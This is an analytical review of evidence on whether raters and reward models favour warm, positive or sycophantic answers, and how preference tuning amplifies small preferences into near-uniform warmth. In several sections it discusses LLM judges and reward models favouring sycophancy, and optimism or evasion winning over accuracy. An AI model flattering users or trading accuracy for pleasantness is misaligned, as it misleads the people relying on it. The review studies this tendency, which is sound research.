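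Relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one answer as showing more of the trait. Cohen's kappa (κ) here measures agreement between the raters' choices and Gemini's picks, corrected for chance. With two answers in random order, chance agreement is one half, so κ is twice the agreement rate, minus 1. In PRISM, for example, Gemini picked one answer as friendlier in 41 per cent of pairs, and raters chose the friendlier answer in 61.5 per cent of those. That gives a κ of 0.23 and a strength (κ × relevance) of 0.23 × 0.41, or about 0.09.

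A strength of zero means that the trait doesn't predict the raters' choices, and a negative strength means that they tended to choose the answer with less of it. The strength can also be low when raters like a trait but the answers seldom differ in it, so the table also shows, in brackets, how often the answer with more of the trait won when Gemini found a difference. In MultiPref, both experts and non-experts voted on about 10,000 comparisons. The Arena column uses 10,000 conversations from mid-2024.

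| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More polite | 0.14 (71%) | 0.01 (51%) | 0.15 (63%) |
| Friendlier | 0.12 (71%) | 0.02 (53%) | 0.09 (62%) |
| More empathetic | 0.10 (73%) | 0.02 (54%) | 0.10 (64%) |
| More enthusiastic | 0.09 (73%) | 0.03 (59%) | 0.02 (56%) |
| More optimistic | 0.05 (70%) | 0.02 (58%) | 0.06 (64%) |
| Compliments the question | 0.06 (74%) | 0.02 (57%) | 0.01 (58%) |
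| Longer | 0.34 (68%) | 0.16 (58%) | 0.26 (64%) |

All the figures lean the same way, but Arena's voters show almost no preference for politeness or friendliness. This can be consistent with the 64 per cent in Arena's own analysis, because the difference between a slightly friendlier answer and its alternative is much smaller than the difference between an extremely enthusiastic answer and a neutral one. Enthusiasm also has the highest strength of the tone traits in the Arena column. The two analyses may also cover different periods, and according to Arena, recent models are more emotionally expressive than their predecessors.

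The table shows that Arena's users, who vote on answers to their own requests, chose the more optimistic answer 58 per cent of the time, while MultiPref's annotators, who judged answers to requests from existing collections, chose it 70 per cent of the time. The psychology of bad news suggested the opposite, that people would favour optimistic answers more when the request was their own. But Arena users often test models with code and puzzles, which involve little personal news, so this isn't a fair test of the prediction.

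Length could explain much of the MultiPref column, since longer answers win there almost as reliably as friendly ones, and Findeis and colleagues didn't control for one trait when measuring another. They found that experts and non-experts favoured the same traits, though experts less strongly, and that GPT-4 Turbo favoured them most strongly. For formal language, the strength of the preference was 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.10 to 0.13 for people. If the same pattern holds for tone, data from AI raters, such as UltraFeedback, may exaggerate a preference that people do have.

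Refusals help to explain why negative answers do poorly on Arena. When Gemini rated one answer as more of a refusal than the other, that answer won only about one time in eight. If some curt refusals were counted as "slightly dismissive" in Arena's analysis, part of the 78 per cent comes from users who wanted an answer of any kind.

Findeis and colleagues compared the experimental Llama 4 Maverick with the version that Meta released to the public. The experimental version scored 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.97 for length and 0.96 for bold and italic text, out of a maximum of 1. Because all three were so much higher, we can't tell from its votes alone which of these features people liked.

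The choice of judge can also reverse a result. Findeis and colleagues had both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 compare answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with answers from GPT-4o. For politeness, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strength of 0.47 with the Gemini judge and −0.22 with the Claude judge, so the judges disagreed about which model was more polite. They were closer on friendliness, at 0.48 and 0.35. Using judges from two companies and labeling some of the data by hand is an easy way to avoid relying on one model's idea of politeness.

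All these tests look only for traits that someone thought to list. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead splits a reward model's internal activity into many features and has GPT-4o describe what activates each one. The features that rose with human preference often concerned accuracy, technical competence and ethics, including respectful communication. These are illustrative examples from a very large number of features, so the lack of a "cheerfulness" feature among them is weak evidence against a preference for tone. They do support another explanation for the win rates, that raters reward competent answers and competent answers are often pleasant.

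### Writing one answer in two tones

Rewriting an answer in another tone rules out this rival explanation if the content stays the same. The warm and neutral answers about the candle shop in the first section would make a poor test pair, because the warm one is longer (43 words against 24) and only the warm one gives advice about the lease. A fairer pair would be "On these figures, the plan is weak, because your savings would cover less than seven months' rent" and "I'm sorry, but the plan is weak, because your savings would cover less than seven months' rent." Both have 17 words and give the same verdict.

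*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports a very similar experiment. The researchers took replies that told someone they were in the wrong, 50 written by people and 50 by models, and had models rewrite them to engage more receptively with the person while keeping the verdict. Participants saw each original beside its rewrite in random order. Rewriting made the human replies 2.7 standard deviations more receptive but only 6.5 words longer on average, and the model replies 2.2 standard deviations more receptive with almost no change in length. Participants saw the added receptiveness as valuable. The experiment compared two wordings of the same bad news, which the experiments on messengers did not do, and the result favours the more considerate wording.

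The experiment covers a narrow part of the question. Receptive wording isn't the same as cheerful wording, and the researchers kept only the replies whose rewrites were at least one standard deviation more receptive, so it tests large changes in manner. Rewriting can also improve an answer in other ways, such as by fixing clumsy sentences in a hurried human comment. One safeguard is to rewrite both versions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* did this when preparing its training data. GPT-4o first made each answer warm, then removed the warmth to make a cold version. The researchers checked 100 of the results by hand.

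The instructions for rewriting also need checking. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, instructs a model to write warm and cold versions of a text while preserving "all original ideas and arguments". But the warm version must also include "hopeful perspectives", which can change the content. If the warm version of a weak business plan mentions that many shops recover after a slow start, raters may be choosing the more optimistic forecast, as the cancer patients in Houston did. Raters could also choose the warm version because they dislike officialese, since the cold version must be detached and bureaucratic. It would be better to compare the warm version with a neutral one.

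In two other studies, the more positive version lost. The first, *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), had annotators compare two clean versions of each of 100 abusive messages, one that kept the original feeling and one that was excessively polite. They chose the polite version only 21 per cent of the time. But they were asked which version better preserved the writer's intent while removing the abuse, and making an angry message polite changes its intent almost by definition. The result shows how much the instructions matter, but it is weak evidence of which message people would rather receive.

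*Echoes of Norms* (2026) tested chatbots that reply to hateful posts in online communities. Replies that asked emotional questions in a positive tone were rated lower for quality and credibility than most other styles, and participants often found them idealised and lacking in real feeling. They were too mild to condemn the post and had too little substance to show empathy. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the replies differed in more than tone. Still, people plausibly rated these replies lower because they were too nice for the occasion.

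A fuller experiment would vary accuracy as well as tone. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check a chatbot's claims, has suitable materials. It includes a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each in a neutral version and a warm version made from the neutral text, with emojis. A tester could show raters these answers in pairs and measure how often they prefer a warm wrong answer to a neutral right one. That figure would matter more to users than a preference between two correct answers, since it would show how often people give up accuracy for tone.

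### How large and how general the preference is

Raters lean modestly towards positive answers. On Chatbot Arena, a fair estimate is that a positive tone wins 51 to 54 votes in 100 against a neutral one when the answers are otherwise alike. The figure for very positive answers is 64 per cent, but it also reflects much else that accompanies the tone. The preference looks stronger in MultiPref and PRISM, though no figures yet separate it from the effect of length. It weakens or reverses for coding, for users who want to be insulted and for a large minority of users in general. The evidence for a preference for considerate wording is better than that for optimism about facts, because none of these datasets includes a check on whether the more optimistic answer was true.

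Even a preference this small could change a model noticeably. If tuning fully maximised the reward minus the KL penalty, it would multiply the odds of a positive answer over a neutral one by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward and β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 0.1, Caoui's lower estimate of 0.054 multiplies the odds by 1.7 and the higher one of 0.177 by 5.9. A model that began with 12 positive answers for every 88 neutral ones would end up giving positive answers 19 per cent of the time under the lower estimate and 44 per cent under the higher one. Both figures assume that the reward model matches the raters' preference exactly.

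## Testing whether reward models enlarge the preference

A preference for positive answers can still grow in two ways after raters have made their choices. The reward model may give positivity more weight than the raters did (overweighting). Tuning may also turn modestly higher scores for positive answers into a model that gives them almost every time (amplification). Amplification follows from the mathematics of tuning and can happen even if the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly. Overweighting has to be measured, and most existing measurements concern features of an answer other than its tone.

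### How tuning amplifies a small lead

For a question x, tuning looks for the probabilities π(y|x) that maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The sum covers all possible answers y. The solution turns out to be

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r = β · log(π\*/π_ref) + β · log Z, and put the result into J:

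J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π\*(y|x) )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. J is therefore largest when π equals π\*. In other words, a fully tuned model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Z cancels when one compares two answers, which gives the rule for the odds used at the end of the previous section:

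π\*(A) / π\*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose a model starts out giving warm and neutral answers equally often, and raters prefer the warm one 64 per cent of the time. A faithful reward model scores the warm answer higher by ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. With β at 1, the odds of a warm answer become 1.78 to 1, so the tuned model gives warm answers 64 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 315 to 1, and it gives warm answers 99.7 per cent of the time.

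The table repeats the calculation for weaker preferences, including 51 to 54 per cent, which seemed a fair estimate of the preference for a positive tone on Chatbot Arena. Ziegler and colleagues used β values of 0.1 and 0.03 when they tuned models to summarise texts.

| Raters choosing the warm answer | Warm answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 79% |
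| 54% | 54% | 83% | 99.5% |
| 64% | 64% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

(Some papers, including the one by Shapira and colleagues, write β for what is 1/β here, so that a higher β means stronger tuning.)

The column for β = 1 matches the raters only because the model started at 50:50. If it had started with 12 warm answers in 100, the same 64 per cent preference would have taken it to about 20 in 100. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the general point that the standard method fails to reproduce the raters' split even with a perfect reward model, because the KL penalty carries over the starting model's biases. In the extreme case, the minority's preference disappears, which they call preference collapse. Without any penalty, a 51 per cent preference is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. They also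 imagine people who prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and a model that favours apples by 90 to 10. From an even start, a β of about 0.39 would produce that shift.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. If the aim is to give each person the answer they would prefer, without knowing anything about them, always giving the warm answer satisfies 64 per cent of people. Copying the raters' split satisfies only 54 per cent (0.64² + 0.36²), because the model often gives a warm answer to someone who wanted a neutral one, or the reverse. But if the model always gives the warm answer, the other 36 per cent never get the tone they like, and the model is far more uniformly warm than human writers are.

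Amplification affects how consistently a model is warm, while overweighting affects how far it favours warmth over other qualities, such as accuracy. Suppose raters choose an accurate answer over a less accurate one in the same tone 69 per cent of the time, which is a gap of 0.8. If the accurate answer is neutral and the other is warm, warmth reduces the accurate answer's lead by 0.58, to 0.22. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before tuning, then at β = 0.1 the tuned model gives the accurate one 90 per cent of the time. But if the reward model gives warmth twice as much weight as the raters do, the less accurate answer leads by 0.35, and the tuned model gives it 97 per cent of the time.

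Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. If half the answers are warm and only tone affects the score, the user gets a neutral answer only when all N are neutral. With four candidates, 94 per cent of the final answers are warm. The size of the preference doesn't matter here, because a warm answer wins whether its score is higher by 0.04 or by 0.58. When the answers also differ in quality, a small preference for warmth decides far fewer cases.

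### Where practice departs from the formula

The example assumes that there are only two kinds of answer, that they are equal apart from tone, and that training reaches its optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could check the last assumption in their review classifier experiment because the reward was a known formula. They approximated the best possible model by sampling many continuations and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the tuned model was still well short of the optimum, though further training largely closed the gap.

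The value of β is also hard to interpret by itself, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a variance of 1. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 3, rescaling would cut the warm answer's lead from 0.58 to 0.19, and β = 0.1 would then produce 87 per cent warm answers instead of 99.7 per cent. For their story continuations, they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence instead of fixing β in advance.

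That divergence was 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for the task of writing happy continuations. A model that gives warm answers half the time can switch to giving them every time with a divergence of at most 0.69 nats. A penalty of this kind therefore leaves plenty of room for a change of tone, although the model will also diverge in other ways that raise its reward.

Answers with the same tone also vary in quality, and this variation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose all neutral answers score 1.0, while 95 per cent of warm ones score 0.8 and the other 5 per cent score 2.0. Warm answers are worse on average, at 0.86. With β at 1, tuning reduces their share from 50 to 48 per cent. With β at 0.1, it raises their share to 99.9 per cent, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few excellent ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are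 possible, so a reward model's average scores for warm and neutral answers don't always predict the effect of strong tuning.

They also point out that tuning can do little when the starting model almost never, or almost always, shows a trait. At low values of β, a trait has to be very rare for its rarity to limit tuning in this way. With a rater preference of 64 per cent and β at 0.1, a model that starts with one warm answer in 100 ends with 76 in 100, while one that starts with one in 10,000 ends with only about three in 100.

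### Scores for single words

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour pleasant language. Ten open reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 possible answers for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3, including pieces of words and computer code. One small Gemma-based model gave its top scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope".

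Christian and colleagues then looked up the tokens in AFINN, a list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The reward models generally scored positive words higher. In 8 of the 10 models, the same difference in AFINN rating also changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones. This was true of 9 models when the question asked for the "best" thing.

The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words scored higher, and the slope was steeper among them on average, though only 5 of the 10 models clearly followed this pattern.

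This reversal counts against reading the first result as a general preference for positivity. A reward model that judged only whether the word suited the question would produce both results, because "love" is a sensible answer to the question about the greatest thing but not to the one about the worst. A strong general preference would keep pleasant words ahead even where they were wrong. The counts of 8 and 9 models against 5 may reflect a weaker preference, but ten models that share base models and training data are a small sample for detecting it.

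Christian and colleagues mention another possible sign of such a lean, but it isn't evidence of one, because scores can only be compared between answers to the same question. They used a search program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score, to look for the short answers that one reward model scored highest. The top three-token answer scored 9.4 for the "greatest" thing and 4.6 for the "worst".

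The content of the longer answers is more informative. Starting from the same meaningless string, the search found a phrase about "authentic Love" for the best thing and one beginning "PHD HERE Never measurable, debated" for the worst thing, which avoids naming anything bad. This result comes from one reward model and the text is half-garbled, so it is only a hint that evasive answers may score well when the honest answer is unpleasant.

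All ten models also gave higher scores to more common words as answers to the "best" question, and common words tend to be pleasant. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, only two models still favoured common words on that question, but eight did so on the "worst" question. A reward model can therefore favour some words partly because they appear often in its training text, regardless of what raters chose.

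The same study compares the reward models' rankings with those of people on EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million choices. The models' rankings agreed only moderately with theirs, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.29 (1 would be identical order and 0 no relationship). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. People ranked "Universe" first, but it came 320th in the models' average ranking. "Technology" was about 48th for people and 634th for the models.

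The models seem to overweight warm, emotional ideas at the top of the ranking, but the bottom doesn't fit that pattern. People ranked the Holocaust last, while most of the models placed it substantially higher. If the models generally exaggerated people's feelings about good and bad, they would have kept it at the bottom. The tasks also differed, because visitors to the website saw pictures and chose between pairs, while the models scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. These visitors also weren't the people whose judgements trained the models.

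### Values that come from the base model

A reward model may have preferences that none of its raters expressed, because it starts out as a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that some of the language model's leanings remain in the reward model. They used a psychological word list that distinguishes agency (such as "success" and "freedom") from communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positively worded questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed across 27 negatively worded questions. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

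The underlying language models showed the same contrast, in both their instruction-tuned and base versions. To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The contrast appeared again, and they found it "surprisingly durable" as they varied the source and amount of data.

This shows how reward models could inherit positivity, but it isn't evidence that they do, because "love" and "freedom" are both pleasant words. If the reward model keeps some of the positive lean in human text, that lean will affect tuning twice, through the starting probabilities π_ref and through the reward r. Even a small lean in the reward could matter. Suppose raters are indifferent to tone, but the reward model has inherited a tendency to score warm answers 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, a model that began by giving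 warm answers half the time would end up giving them 73 per cent of the time.

If a tuned model is too positive and its reward model favours positive answers, the raters may still not be the cause. One way to check is to train reward models from different base models on the same comparisons. Any difference in how much they favour positive answers can't come from the raters.

### How reward models come to rely on simple cues

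A reward model can also overweight a feature by learning a rule that is too simple. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on 25 overlapping samples each of PRISM and a second dataset of human preferences. Each comparison was in 20 of the samples and missing from 5, so they could measure how well the models predicted a choice with and without having trained on it.

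The reward models predicted raters' choices well on new comparisons when raters had chosen the longer answer or the one that complied with the request. When raters had chosen a short answer or a refusal, the models did much worse unless that comparison had been in their training data. They had learned to favour longer and more compliant answers, and had memorised the exceptions. Such a model can match its raters well on the training data and still exaggerate their preferences on new questions.

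Friendliness could become such a cue, since it is easy to detect and friendlier answers usually won in PRISM. But the closest evidence suggests otherwise. Verhoeven and colleagues also labelled answers for three forms of sycophancy, which together contributed little to the models' predictions. One form was accepting the user's framing without question. When only the preferred answer did this, the models predicted the choice less accurately on new comparisons, so they didn't seem to favour such answers by default. These are statistical associations, and the models may treat praise or a cheerful tone differently.

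### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

Associations between positivity and reward can mislead because positive answers often have other advantages. To deal with this, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to change the feature of interest and then to change it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original.

One of their film reviews shows why the second rewrite is necessary. The original opened with a vowel ("It wsa great to see") and was full of typos, and a reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to open with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6, so the opening letter made no difference. Without the second rewrite, the reward model would seem to penalize opening vowels.

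Reber and colleagues applied the method to sentiment and found larger effects than they got by comparing the average scores of positive and negative texts. Earlier comparisons of averages could therefore understate how much reward models respond to sentiment. But the rewrites sometimes changed what an answer claimed. The table gives four of the ten examples they print from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data. The scores come from a reward model called ArmoRM, which uses a narrow scale.

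| What the rewrites changed | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| What a degree "prepares you" for, or is "unable to" do | 0.109 | 0.039 |
| Bouillabaisse as a "wonderful" or "disappointing" example of a soup | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| Relaxation exercises that are "great" or "frustrating" to try | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| "Enjoying" or "suffering from" a cigarette a day | 0.049 | 0.052 |

The positive version scored higher in eight of the ten examples, lower in one and the same in one. The largest difference is in the first row, where the negative version answers a different question. A reward model should give that a lower score regardless of tone. In the second row, the user had apparently asked for an example of a seafood soup, and calling it disappointing is unhelpful as well as gloomy. In the last two rows, the versions come closer to differing only in tone, and the score differences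 are small and in opposite directions.

The method can show that a reward model responds to positivity, but it doesn't include human judgements of the same rewrites. People might also prefer the version that calls the soup wonderful, perhaps just as strongly.

### Where reward models and people disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models with people, which *RATE* does not, but it tests other features. The researchers used Reber and colleagues' double rewrites to make answers longer, more structured (with lists, for example), more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority's choice. They scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data.

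Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, which leaves out the change of sign. People leaned slightly against these features and the models leaned towards them, so the models were not just enlarging a preference that people have.

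For jargon, the problem may have started in the training data, where raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two contained it. The reward models seem to have turned this slight lead into a much stronger preference, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. The raters may have been choosing expertise rather than jargon, since the two often appear together in ordinary answers. When the rewrites separated them, people no longer preferred jargon, but the reward models still did.

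None of the five features is valence. Sycophancy comes closest, because the researchers' example of a sycophantic answer calls exercise "truly amazing" and praises the user's "insightful question". On this feature, the reward models chose the altered answer about as often as people did, or slightly less often. They disagreed with the majority on about 41 per cent of pairs, but this does not prove bias, because when people are split almost evenly on a pair, even a perfect reward model will disagree with the majority vote of three people nearly half the time.

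Language models acting as judges did enlarge the preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. A reward model trained on such judges' choices could fit its data perfectly and still favour sycophantic answers more than people do. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

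The study also records only which answer the reward model scored higher, not by how much, which weakens any claim about the size of a preference. Suppose raters choose the warm answer in 54 per cent of cases on every pair. A reward model that learned this accurately would score the warm answer 0.16 higher each time, so the study would count it as preferring the warm answer 100 per cent of the time, which looks like a large exaggeration. That count does predict the result of best-of-N sampling, but it doesn't show that the reward model misjudged its raters. This problem can't explain the jargon result, where people and models leaned in different directions, but it could make a slight, accurately learned preference for positivity look like overweighting.

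### What a direct test would compare

A direct test would combine the human comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with rewrites that change only the tone, and would use the size of the score difference. The tester would first rewrite each answer into a positive and a neutral version with the same facts, verdict and length. Removing a feature appears harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated simple rewrites 9.38 out of 10 when they added a feature and 7.97 when they removed one, while a method that used evidence to guide the rewrite reached 9.32 for removal. People should still check that no positive tone remains in the neutral version.

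Next, raters compare the versions, ideally the same raters who produced the training data, following the same instructions. If they choose the positive version 60 per cent of the time, that implies a gap of about 0.4 between the two versions' reward scores. An average gap of 0.8 in the reward model's scores would mean that it overweights the preference, while 0.2 would mean that it underweights it. Since raters' preferences vary with the request, the tester should compare the figures separately for coding, personal advice and other types of request, using questions that weren't in the training data.

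The test also needs pairs that differ in accuracy but not in tone, because the reward model may exaggerate every preference, not just the one for positivity. If it makes every gap twice as large as the raters' choices imply, tuning with it has the same effect as halving β, and the balance between accuracy and tone stays the same. If it doubles only the gap for tone and matches the raters on accuracy, it will score a pleasant response above a more accurate one in cases where the raters would choose the accurate one.

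Some of the questions should have unpleasant correct answers, like the question about the worst thing ever. For the candle shop example, one pair could give the same correct warning that the plan will probably fail, worded kindly in one answer and plainly in the other. Another pair could set the plain warning against a cheerful prediction of success. A reward model that scores the kind wording higher may only have learned to reward politeness, but one that favors the cheerful prediction more strongly than its raters do has learned to reward optimism over accuracy.

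The test would have to be fairly large. With 100 pairs and three votes on each, the raters' share has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 51 per cent from 54. At β = 0.1, a share of 51 per cent would produce a tuned model that is warm 60 per cent of the time, while 54 per cent would produce one that is warm 83 per cent of the time. About 2,400 independent votes would reduce the margin to 2 points. If the test found overweighting, developers could retrain the reward model on pairs chosen to correct it, but amplification would remain, because it doesn't depend on any error in the reward model.

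## Comparing models before and after tuning

To find out what preference tuning contributes to a finished model's tone, a tester has to take one model at each stage of its training, give every version the same prompts and see at which stage the tone changes. If V is the average valence of a version's text, the positivity gap of the finished model splits into four parts:

V_final − V_human = (V_base − V_human) + (V_SFT − V_base) + (V_pref − V_SFT) + (V_final − V_pref)

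The difference in positivity between a finished model and people has four parts. The first, between people and the base model, comes from the text the base model learned from. The second, between the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning, comes from the example answers. The third, between that version and the one after preference tuning, is the only part that tests the claim about preference tuning. The fourth comes from any later reinforcement learning. Most published comparisons report only the sum of the last three, because few developers release the versions between the base model and the finished one. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception.

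### Getting comparable text from a base model

The main practical difficulty is that a base model doesn't naturally answer as an assistant. If it continues the asker's message about the candle shop, the text will sound like a worried shopkeeper, and scoring it against a chatbot's advice would compare two different speakers.

One solution is to have every version continue a text that a person began. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) did this in English and Czech in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, though they measured grammatical style, not sentiment. The base models continued from the first 500 words without an instruction. The tuned models tended to treat the passage as a task, for example by summarising it or answering questions in it, so they needed an instruction to continue in the same style. The two kinds of model therefore received slightly different prompts,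 a problem that affects any test of this kind, whether it measures style or sentiment.

Another solution is prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening words of a reply and each model continues from there. This starts the base model partway through an answer, but the opening also affects the tone of the rest. A tester can also format the prompt as a transcript with labelled speakers, ending where the assistant's reply should begin.

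Base models can continue such transcripts partly because recent ones were trained on a good deal of chatbot output. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) quote a reply in which the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes itself as an assistant "created by Anthropic". A base model that imitates earlier chatbots may also have picked up their tone, in which case a before-and-after comparison will miss part of the effect of tuning. For this reason, Milička and colleagues value davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model. They compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated later metal.

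### Stories continued at four stages

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison by stage. The researchers cut off published short stories at four points and had four versions of OLMo 3 32B finish them: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the final version after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A classifier then gave each sentence one emotion label. The table shows the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. "Unpleasant" combines three of their emotion groups, covering conflict, fear and sadness.

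| Writer | Warm | Unpleasant | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral | Warm minus unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.4% | 36.6% | 21.0% | 28.7% | −30.2 |
| Base model | 1.5% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 13.2% | −49.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4.5% | 28.2% | 26.0% | 35.0% | −23.7 |
| After DPO | 5.7% | 29.6% | 13.6% | 43.1% | −23.9 |
| Final model | 5.6% | 28.9% | 13.0% | 45.1% | −23.3 |

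(The remaining sentences belong to a mixed group that includes amusement, optimism and embarrassment.)

If the last column serves as a rough measure of valence, the final model is 6.9 points more positive than people. The four parts of that gap are

6.9 = −19.1 + 25.6 − 0.2 + 0.6

The base model is much more negative than the human writers, and supervised fine-tuning makes it more positive than they are. Preference tuning with DPO then adds almost no positivity, but it replaces surprise and curiosity with neutral narration. The final model writes slightly fewer warm sentences than people do, so it scores as more positive on this measure only because it writes fewer unpleasant ones.

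The jump of 25.6 points is less reliable than it looks. The base model received only the story so far, while the other versions received it in a chat format with instructions. Li and colleagues also sampled all the text at a temperature of 1.2, which raises the chance of unlikely words above the model's own probabilities. Based on their word and sentence counts, the base model's sentences average about 41 words, compared with 16 for people. This suggests that the text was partly incoherent, and a very long sentence gives a classifier more chances to detect anger. The step from supervised fine-tuning to DPO is a fairer comparison because both versions had the same prompts and settings, although sentences still shortened from about 23 words to 16.

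This null result covers one model's fiction. Li and colleagues didn't examine the preference data, so the preferred answers may not have been more positive than the rejected ones. The model also had instructions to keep the story's tone, which leaves less room for cheerfulness than a request for advice would.

Three other families, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, changed in a similar direction between the base and finished versions. In their *New Yorker* continuations, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 55–68 per cent to 33–39 per cent, close to the human figure of 41 per cent. The gap between models and people also depends on which writers are used for comparison. The final OLMo model falls about 20 points short of *New Yorker* writers on this measure, but only about 6 points short of the amateurs on StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

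### Summaries with less emotion

Preference tuning also seems to dull the sentiment of summaries. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They scored the summaries with sentiment classifiers and measured the variance of the scores. The variance was 0.210 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with a reward model reduced it to between 0.184 and 0.073, depending on the settings, and DPO to between 0.168 and 0.141. The paper gives the reductions as 30–40 per cent for reinforcement learning and 25–30 per cent for DPO, but its figures work out to 12–65 per cent and 20–33 per cent.

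Variance can fall without the average becoming more positive. If half the summaries score 0.6 and half score −0.6, moving them all halfway to zero leaves the average unchanged but makes the negative summaries more positive. Someone who tested the model only on complaints would conclude that it was too cheerful, while someone who tested it only on rave reviews would conclude that it was too negative. Tuning can therefore soften bad news even if nothing in training favoured good news. In an example from Krasitskii and colleagues, a fine-tuned model calls a situation "deeply concerning" and the preference-tuned model replaces this with a neutral statement of fact.

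Their explanation of the cause is harder to accept. They attribute most of the flattening to the KL penalty because a higher beta went with a lower variance. But the penalty pulls the model towards the fine-tuned version, whose summaries were the most emotional of all, so a high enough beta would keep the variance at 0.210. Under the formula, variance could fall with light tuning and recover with heavier tuning, but then the reward, not the penalty, would have started the fall. The flattening itself has some independent support, since three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the tuned ones more neutral.

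The evidence on individual languages is weaker than the paper suggests. Krasitskii and colleagues tested English, Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Hungarian, Italian and Spanish, partly with translated texts. They report that flattening occurred in all eight and was worst in languages with complex word forms, such as Finnish and Hungarian. But their table for individual languages gives the variance only after tuning, so readers can't tell how much each language lost. English has the lowest variance in the table, at 0.121, compared with 0.163 for Finnish and 0.175 for Hungarian.

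### Poems that people find pleasant

The best evidence for the claim comes from poetry. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it write four-line poems on everyday subjects. People compared the poems in pairs, and the researchers used their choices to work out the most pleasant and the most original poem on each of four subjects. Tuned models wrote all four of the most pleasant poems, and the base model wrote all four of the most original. In the winning poems about coffee, one tuned model called it "a soothing friend", while the base model wrote about neurotransmitters going insane.

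Pleasantness was also positively correlated with preference, with a rank correlation of 0.34, compared with −0.08 for originality. One would expect this if raters' taste for pleasant writing had shaped the tuned models.

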